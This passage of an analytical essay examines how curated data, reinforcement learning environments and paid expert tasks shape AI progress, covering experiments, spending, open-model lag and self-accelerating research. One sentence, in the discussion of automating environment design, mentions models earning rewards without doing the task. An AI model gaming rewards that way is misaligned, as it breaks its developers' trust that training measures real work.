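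A thousand examples probably teach a model to write long, careful solutions using the mathematics it learned in pretraining, since so few examples can hardly teach it the mathematics itself. The results may therefore not apply to skills that pretraining barely covers.

*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 1,000 controlled experiments on how to build a dataset of worked reasoning. Taking questions from one or two good sources worked better than mixing many sources, and having the teacher model answer each question several times also helped. The final dataset had 1.2 million examples, so a small set isn't always enough. Removing answers that failed a check brought no significant benefit. This is some evidence against the view that the verifier makes the data good, at least when a strong teacher writes the answers. Even a wrong answer from such a teacher may contain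 useful reasoning.

### More environments or more tasks?

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes three ways a developer can expand this kind of data: more attempts at a fixed set of tasks, more tasks under the same rules, or new environments with different rules. The paper argues that models often fail when the rules change because they have trained in too few environments.

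*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) tested the value of variety directly, using 400 small environments for tasks such as sorting lists, solving Sudoku puzzles and finding integrals. Each environment has a difficulty setting, a verifier and a program that generates unlimited problems. Checking an answer is often far easier than finding one. For an integration problem, for example, the program can choose a function, differentiate it and give the model the derivative to integrate.

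They trained four models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of these environments and tested them on 50 others. For all four models, accuracy on the unseen environments rose with the number of training environments. Since a single environment can supply endless problems and the training set-up was otherwise the same, the improvement must have come from the variety of environments and not from the amount of data.

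The difficulty of the problems also mattered. In the main version of the method, each environment starts with its easiest problems and moves up a level whenever the model gets at least 90% right at the current top level. When Zeng and colleagues kept the problems easy, the model mastered them and stopped learning. When they drew problems from a very wide range, most were too easy or too hard for the model to learn from.

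They then took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning on 136,000 problems. Another 1,100 GPU-hours on the 400 environments raised its average score on six tests of mathematics, programming and logic by 3.37 points, while another 3,600 GPU-hours on the old problems raised it by 0.49 points. The new training material helped, but the new run also adjusted the difficulty to the model, which is arguably an algorithm, so the comparison doesn't isolate the environments' contribution.

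The researchers also got scores about 2 points higher with their environments than with DeepMath-103K, a set of mathematics problems that took about $138,000 and 127,000 GPU-hours to build. They call their approach far more cost-efficient, but they don't give a cost for writing their 400 environments by hand.

### Do the gains carry over to other tasks?

The six tests in that experiment are better evidence of transfer than the 50 held-out environments, which the same team wrote in the same style as the training environments. A model that practises sorting lists by hand and then does better at contest mathematics has learned something fairly general.

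*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) offers similar evidence. It compared training Llama 3.1 8B on 25,000 real programming-contest problems with training it on 20,000 synthetic problems spread over four environments. The synthetic set led to better results on mathematics, which neither set was meant to teach, and a higher chance of solving a programming problem in at least one of ten attempts. The two sets also differed in who wrote the problems, so the variety of environments may not fully explain the gains.

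Transfer was only partial in the household experiments. Before training, the model succeeded at the two unseen task types 42.8% and 21.2% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the other four types raised each rate by about 15 points, but the model still failed at the second unseen type nearly two-thirds of the time. One founder also told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other abilities.

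All of these models are small, and most of the tasks are puzzles or games. The experiments don't show how much practice in a copy of Salesforce improves a frontier model's legal work, a question closer to the ones laboratories are paying to answer.

### What laboratories pay

The people Barber and Denain interviewed mostly put the price of a single task at $200 to $2,000, with rare software tasks costing $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product as complex as Slack. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. Laboratories pay four to five times as much for exclusive use of an environment.

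Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, explain why laboratories might pay so much. They assumed that each attempt at a task would soon take 500,000 tokens, that the model would make 64 attempts, and that compute was worth the $15 per million tokens that xAI charged for output from Grok 4:

500,000 × 64 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 = $480.

If a developer uses each task in five training runs, it spends $2,400 of compute on it, so saving a few hundred dollars on a badly made task would waste more money than it saves. The authors run Mechanize, which sells environments, so the conclusion suits their business. The $2,400 estimate is also probably high for an average task. Attempts at the time took about 100,000 tokens, which would bring the compute cost to $480 over the five runs, and the price a company charges includes its profit.

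They predicted that laboratories would move away from tasks generated by programs. Zeng and colleagues' results don't support a general rule against such tasks, at least for small models. But experts carefully designed each of those environments, so the problems required more expert work than the ease of generating each one suggests.

Total spending is much less certain. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, estimated that Anthropic was spending tens of millions a year on environments for coding and computer use, and expected that to grow three- to fivefold into 2026, which would still be under half a billion dollars. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending in the billions, but that includes all data-related costs.

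Mercor's finances give a second indication of the market's size. In November 2026 its chief executive announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. He had earlier said that its annualized revenue had reached $2 billion, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. That rate is higher than Mercor's average for the first half of 2026, when it took in $614 million, according to a report by The Information that was based on a financial document and relayed in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* ("The AI 'data factory' behind OpenAI and Anthropic"; Qiezi, 2026). About 91% of the $614 million came from developers of foundation models, and Mercor paid about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors.

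Compute costs far more. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) give figures from Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing.

| Spending | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Model developers' payments to Mercor, first half of 2026 | about $560 million | Press report of a financial document |
| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure, 2025 | $7.33 billion | Company prospectus |
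| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | Company prospectus |
| The part of that for training, research and internal use | at least $5.93 billion | Tom's Hardware's estimate from the prospectus |
| OpenAI's research and development compute, 2026 | about $19 billion | Projection cited by Barber and Denain |

Mercor's model-developer customers together paid it less than a tenth of what Anthropic alone spent on compute for research and related uses. Mercor has several large competitors, so total spending on expert data is higher, but it would have to be many times higher to rival spending on compute.

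Expert-written tasks could contribute more to progress than their small share of spending suggests. Laboratories can buy more compute by signing a contract, but producing more good tasks means finding more experts, supervising them and checking their work. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees named quality control as the main limit on growth. If laboratories can't quickly buy more good tasks, the tasks may be worth much more to them than they pay.

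### Does the need for hand-made data point to slower progress?

Millidge compares this industry to the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, programs that applied rules written by specialists. He reasons that a system needing so many hand-made examples must lack something central to learning, and he now expects artificial general intelligence slightly later than he did. Covering every human skill this way would be slow and extremely expensive, and he doubts it would suddenly lead to superintelligence.

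Patel agrees that models learn inefficiently. He estimates that a person takes in about 200 million words before adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. He also argues that larger models won't close this gap. In the scaling law, making a model infinitely large removes only the loss due to limited model size. For Chinchilla, the loss due to limited data could then rise from 0.075 to about 0.157 without changing the total, so the model would need about a seventh as much text. Patel estimates a reduction of about tenfold, far less than the gap of thousands or millions of times between models and people.

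But he doesn't think this inefficiency stops models from becoming useful. A company trains a person for one career, whereas it can copy a trained model as often as it likes. Suppose that teaching a model a skill takes 300 experts for a year at $100,000 each, or $30 million. If people use the skill a billion times, the training costs three cents a use. If they use it only a thousand times, it costs $30,000 a use, and hiring a person is cheaper.

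Hand-made data therefore seems practical for automating common tasks, but poorly suited to tasks that are rare or that change faster than experts can write examples. Patel suspects that many jobs include a lot of these rare or fast-changing tasks. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026, even though programming has had more reinforcement learning environments than almost any other field.

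The other reply to Millidge is that training on some tasks can improve performance on others. Expert systems couldn't apply their rules to problems nobody had foreseen, but the models in Zeng and colleagues' experiments improved on environments they hadn't been trained on. If each new skill takes fewer expert examples than the last, covering the economy could cost much less than Millidge fears. Laboratories must have records that would show whether this is happening, but they haven't published them. Rising sales at companies like Mercor don't settle the question, because laboratories might be paying more per skill or teaching their models more skills.

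## If data drives progress, will progress speed up, slow down or spread?

People who agree that better data has driven AI progress can still disagree about what happens next. Progress could speed up if AI systems take over the work of improving data, or slow down if developers run out of data to improve. Rivals could also catch up with the leading companies faster, because training data may be easier to copy than engineering skill.

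### Automating data work

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has noted that many past improvements in pretraining corpora look like work an automated researcher could do by trial and error. Someone proposes a filter, trains a model on the filtered text, checks the scores and tries again. If AI systems could run this loop, training data might improve much faster than it has since 2019.

Mi, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *AI can Autonomously Evolve Pretraining Data Curation*, automated part of the loop with a system called DataEvolve. They took 672 billion tokens of academic web pages from Nemotron-CC and divided them into eight categories by subject and quality. For each category, the system went through 30 rounds of these steps:

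1. One model reads 100 documents and lists their faults, such as broken equations or leftover menus.
2. Another model writes cleaning instructions, starting from the best set so far and a critique of its results.
3. A larger model follows the instructions on 500 documents.
4. A judge model compares 50 of the cleaned documents with the originals, grades each pair from 1 to 10, and writes the critique for the next round.

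The system then applied the highest-scoring instructions to the whole category, which left 504 billion tokens in all. The best instructions mostly removed junk and repaired formatting instead of rewriting the text. They set measurable rules, such as treating passages as duplicates if over 80% identical, and listed things to protect, such as proofs and drug names.

To test the result, Mi and colleagues trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of uncleaned text, text cleaned with lower-scoring instructions from the search, or text cleaned with the best ones.

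| Test | Uncleaned | Lower-scoring instructions | Best instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 27.49 | 32.55 | 46.13 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.31 | 20.61 | 39.12 |
| MedQA | 26.77 | 26.11 | 40.25 |
| MedMCQA | 28.86 | 30.28 | 40.97 |
| Average of the other 14 tests | 44.26 | 45.15 | 44.85 |
| Average of all 18 | 40.17 | 41.20 | 44.13 |

The best instructions beat the lower-scoring ones by 2.93 points, which Mi and colleagues take as proof that the repeated search is essential. But the whole gain came from four multiple-choice tests, and the best instructions did slightly worse on the other 14 tests. Models trained on uncleaned text scored close to guessing on those four, so some of the gain may come from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions.

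The cleaning also took more compute than training the 3-billion-parameter model. The cleaning model, gpt-oss-120b, uses about 5 billion parameters for each token, so reading the original text and writing the cleaned version took at least 1.2 × 10^22 operations, compared with about 9 × 10^21 for the training.

People still chose the corpus, the categories, the models, the grading method and the number of rounds. They also ran the final training tests, because DataEvolve never trained a model to check its own ideas. Mi and colleagues explain that differences between instructions often appeared only after hundreds of billions of training tokens, and that before then the rankings could reverse. Researchers who rely on small, quick tests may therefore pick the wrong instructions. A hundred tests at the scale they used would take 9 × 10^23 FLOP, about 16% of Epoch AI's estimate for training Moonshot's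 Kimi K2.5. An automated researcher could think of more ideas, but would still need the compute to test them.

### Does a better model do better data work?

DataEvolve uses one set of instructions for a whole category. *DataOrchestra* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model, the orchestrator, to make a separate decision for each passage of up to 1,024 tokens. The orchestrator can delete the passage, keep it, or send it to other models that remove junk lines, repair the formatting or add explanations. It also writes an instruction for each rewrite, specifying, for example, which table to rebuild.

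To create training examples for the orchestrator, a much larger model proposed a plan for each passage and the cleaning models carried it out. A checking model then removed any step that changed almost nothing or damaged the text. Huang and colleagues reviewed a sample of its decisions by hand and agreed with over 83% of them. This process produced about 300,000 examples.

Models with 7 billion parameters averaged 47.66% on 11 benchmarks after training on 30 billion tokens of the resulting text, compared with 44.79% for models trained on raw text and 45.74% for those trained with the best competing method.

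The size of the orchestrator made little difference. In tests with 500-million-parameter students, the average score was 39.56% with an orchestrator of 0.6 billion parameters, 39.99% with one of 1.7 billion and 39.42% with one of 4 billion. The largest orchestrator's instructions often stressed preserving the original and led to trivial edits, so Huang and colleagues suspect that it was too cautious.

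These differences are too small to show that the 1.7-billion-parameter orchestrator is better than the larger one. All three orchestrators also learned from the same examples, which limited what a more capable model could add. Still, data work can feed back into faster progress only if better models produce better data, and this experiment found no such effect above 1.7 billion parameters. The studies of rewriting found a similar plateau with larger generators.

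Writing the tasks and verifiers is the part of building reinforcement learning environments that most needs automating. In the 400 environments that Zeng and colleagues used, programs generated the problems, but people wrote those programs. An AI system that wrote environments would also have to avoid flaws that let a model earn rewards without doing the task.

### Diminishing returns from one web crawl

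Filtering has a limit. If half the tokens in a corpus are useless, a perfect filter lets a model train on twice as much useful text with the same compute, but no later filter can repeat that gain. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, similarly point out that a program running at 50% of the hardware's capacity can become only twice as fast, however good the programmer is.

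Huang and colleagues measured how much compute different cleaning methods needed. The table gives results for 500-million-parameter models.

| Cleaning method | Average score | Compute for cleaning (10^18 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.63% | 0 |
| Delete worthless passages | 38.88% | 52 |
| Also delete junk lines | 39.09% | 97 |
| Also repair and expand the remaining text | 39.59% | 1,236 |
| Let the orchestrator choose | 39.99% | 782 |

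Deleting worthless passages gave more than half of the total improvement using a fifteenth of the orchestrator's compute. Training one of these small models takes about 60 × 10^18 FLOP, so the full method used 13 times as much compute for cleaning as for training. The ratio would be much lower for a large model. The orchestrator did better than the fixed pipeline with 37% less compute, so better methods can offset some of the rising compute needed for cleaning.

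Progress in public corpora shows a weak sign of slowing. FLUX is two years newer than DCLM, but its gain over DCLM was only about as large as the average one-year gain between 2019 and 2025.

### What synthetic data would have to do

Synthetic data could prevent a slowdown, but only if it kept helping as models grew and as the same text was rewritten more times. The evidence conflicts on whether rewriting helps large models. Writing and checking the text would also have to take little enough compute to leave a worthwhile net gain.

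A harder requirement is that synthetic data must contain information the best existing model lacks. Text from a stronger model helps a weaker one, but the leading developer has no stronger model to draw on. It needs information from elsewhere, such as a program that checks proofs, a laboratory experiment or users who correct the model's mistakes. Getting such information is already practical in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check many answers. To keep progress going more broadly, developers would need equally reliable ways to check legal advice or a business plan, or evidence that skill in mathematics carries over to such work.

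Economic growth could supply some of this information. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which more capable AI produces more economic output, which brings more data and more money to buy it. Companies create new records every day, even though a web crawl may be finite, and a successful AI company can pay more experts.

Better algorithms that learn more from each token may be another way around a shortage of data. Cunningham and colleagues cite *Algorithmic progress in language models* for the view that most past progress came from such algorithms, which would mean that data need not become a bottleneck. But that study couldn't reliably separate the effect of better algorithms from the effect of better text. If better text produced much of the apparent gain, the study gives little reason to expect algorithms to make up for scarce data.

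### How far behind are open models?

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that rivals can copy data more easily than training tricks. The argument relies on the short lag of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

Epoch AI measures this lag with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Between January and May 2026, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. Epoch AI had earlier measured a lag of three months, or about 7 points.

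Scores for individual models are uncertain. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scores 151.6, a level that Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. But the uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6, 148.4 to 159.3, includes the score of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the same week.

The lag also depends on how people measure it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. By then, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on that index, while GLM-5.2 scored only 51. The 8-point gap on Epoch's index is about as large as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. A follower can therefore match an older model quickly and still be well behind the newest ones.

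The lag is longer on some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Developers can also tune their models for well-known benchmarks, so public scores may make followers look closer than they are. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in July Moonshot released a model that rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks. Ten weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive had said that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Both claims may be right, because they concern different skills.

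### Does distillation explain catching up?

Followers have much less compute than the leaders. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for three models. Epoch AI labels the compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score |
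|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

If these estimates are roughly right, Kimi K2.5 came within 2 points of GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the compute. Something other than compute must explain this, but it could be distillation, better data from the developer itself, or better algorithms.

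The *s1* experiment showed that distillation from a rival's model can work, but the Qwen model it improved already had extensive mathematical knowledge. The experiment doesn't show how much the companies behind Kimi or GLM gained from the answers of their rivals' models.

A rival can collect answers through a leader's public interface, but not the tasks, rubrics and verifiers that the leader used in training. The rival has to think of questions that draw out each skill, then judge which answers are good. If progress depends increasingly on reinforcement learning environments, copying answers might become less useful.

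Data can also spread without distillation, because rivals can buy similar environments. Laboratories pay four to five times as much for exclusive use of an environment, which implies that sellers otherwise offer the same one to several customers.

Methods spread too. SemiAnalysis divides the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents. It says a leading laboratory pulls ahead at the start of each era, then others work out what it did and copy it. Distillation speeds this up, but rivals also learn the method itself. If that is right, an average lag of a few months could depend heavily on when in the cycle someone measures it.

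*America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, attributes Chinese developers' success partly to good researchers, substantial compute, strong pretrained models and improving post-training. It argues that distillation mainly helps with the expensive last step of turning a strong model into one near the frontier.

The four-month lag is good evidence that leaders find it hard to keep an advantage for long, but several explanations fit it. Restrictions on distillation could provide a better test. If the restrictions work and copying answers is the main way rivals catch up, the lag should grow after companies block suspicious accounts. The change from three months to four is too small to settle this, given the uncertainty in the scores.

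If followers catch up quickly and charge less, they could also take customers from the leaders, who would then have less revenue to spend on new data that rivals may soon match. One software executive told Axios that use of open models had surged because the flagship models were "too expensive", and another said that cheaper models could cost up to 50 times less.

### What data changes in the debate about self-accelerating research

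Some researchers expect AI systems to improve AI research so much that progress keeps accelerating without more human researchers or computing power. Cunningham and colleagues work out when this would happen. In their basic model, AI research improves efficiency, meaning that developers need less training compute to reach a given capability. Higher efficiency produces more capable AI, which then helps with further research. Progress accelerates by itself if

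a + b × c > 1.

Each letter is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The first, *a*, is the effect of existing efficiency on the pace of new improvements, and is usually well below 1 because people find the easy ideas first. The second, *b*, is the effect of AI capability on that pace, and *c* is the effect of efficiency on capability. With invented values of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.5, the total, *a* + *bc*, is 0.8, and the growth rate of efficiency falls over time. If *b* is 1.5 instead, the total is 1.15 and that growth rate rises.

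Cunningham and colleagues estimate that acceleration in AI progress would sustain itself only if each extra point on Epoch's capability index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual effect since the launch of coding agents is 9%. Over the 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, research productivity would roughly double at 9% a point, but it would have to triple for acceleration to sustain itself. The 9% figure relies on reported gains among engineers and is very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also think the effect has been growing, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

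Data could strengthen or weaken this loop. If algorithms improve but developers lack the data to use them, c falls. If AI systems clean text, write tasks and check answers well, more capable models will directly produce better data for the next ones. The basic model doesn't include this last effect.

Anson Ho, a researcher writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, suggests another reason data matters here. If most algorithmic gains appear only as training compute grows, automated researchers with a fixed amount of compute may not get far. That limit may apply less to better data, so improved reinforcement learning environments alone could cause very rapid progress. Ho doesn't know how likely this is and leans against extreme acceleration, but still gives about a 15% chance of software becoming 100,000 times as efficient in a year.

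Evidence from pretraining suggests that data work also needs a lot of compute. DataEvolve's rankings were unreliable early in training, and how strict a filter should be can change with scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, with experiments using the rest. If researchers came up with ideas about data faster, the experiments to test them would compete for the same machines. Developing reinforcement learning environments avoids some large pretraining tests, but a model still has to make many long attempts at each task.

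Data spending also complicates estimates of how productive AI research is. The usual measure divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Raising the assumed efficiency gain from 3 times a year to Ho's best guess of 10 times about doubles the result, which makes acceleration look more likely. But Cunningham and colleagues' formula for research effort counts researchers and compute but omits payments to outside experts for data. If those payments have grown faster than other spending, the formula understates the growth of effort and makes research look too productive. Cunningham and colleagues list the share of spending that goes to data among the main things they would like AI companies to publish.

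Even if progress accelerates, it may not do so in every field. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that help with AI research from the broader ones that matter to the rest of the economy, and suggest that a lack of data could hold back the broader ones. An AI system can test a faster training program on a computer within hours, but it may still need someone to collect records of lawyers negotiating mergers before it can learn how they do it.
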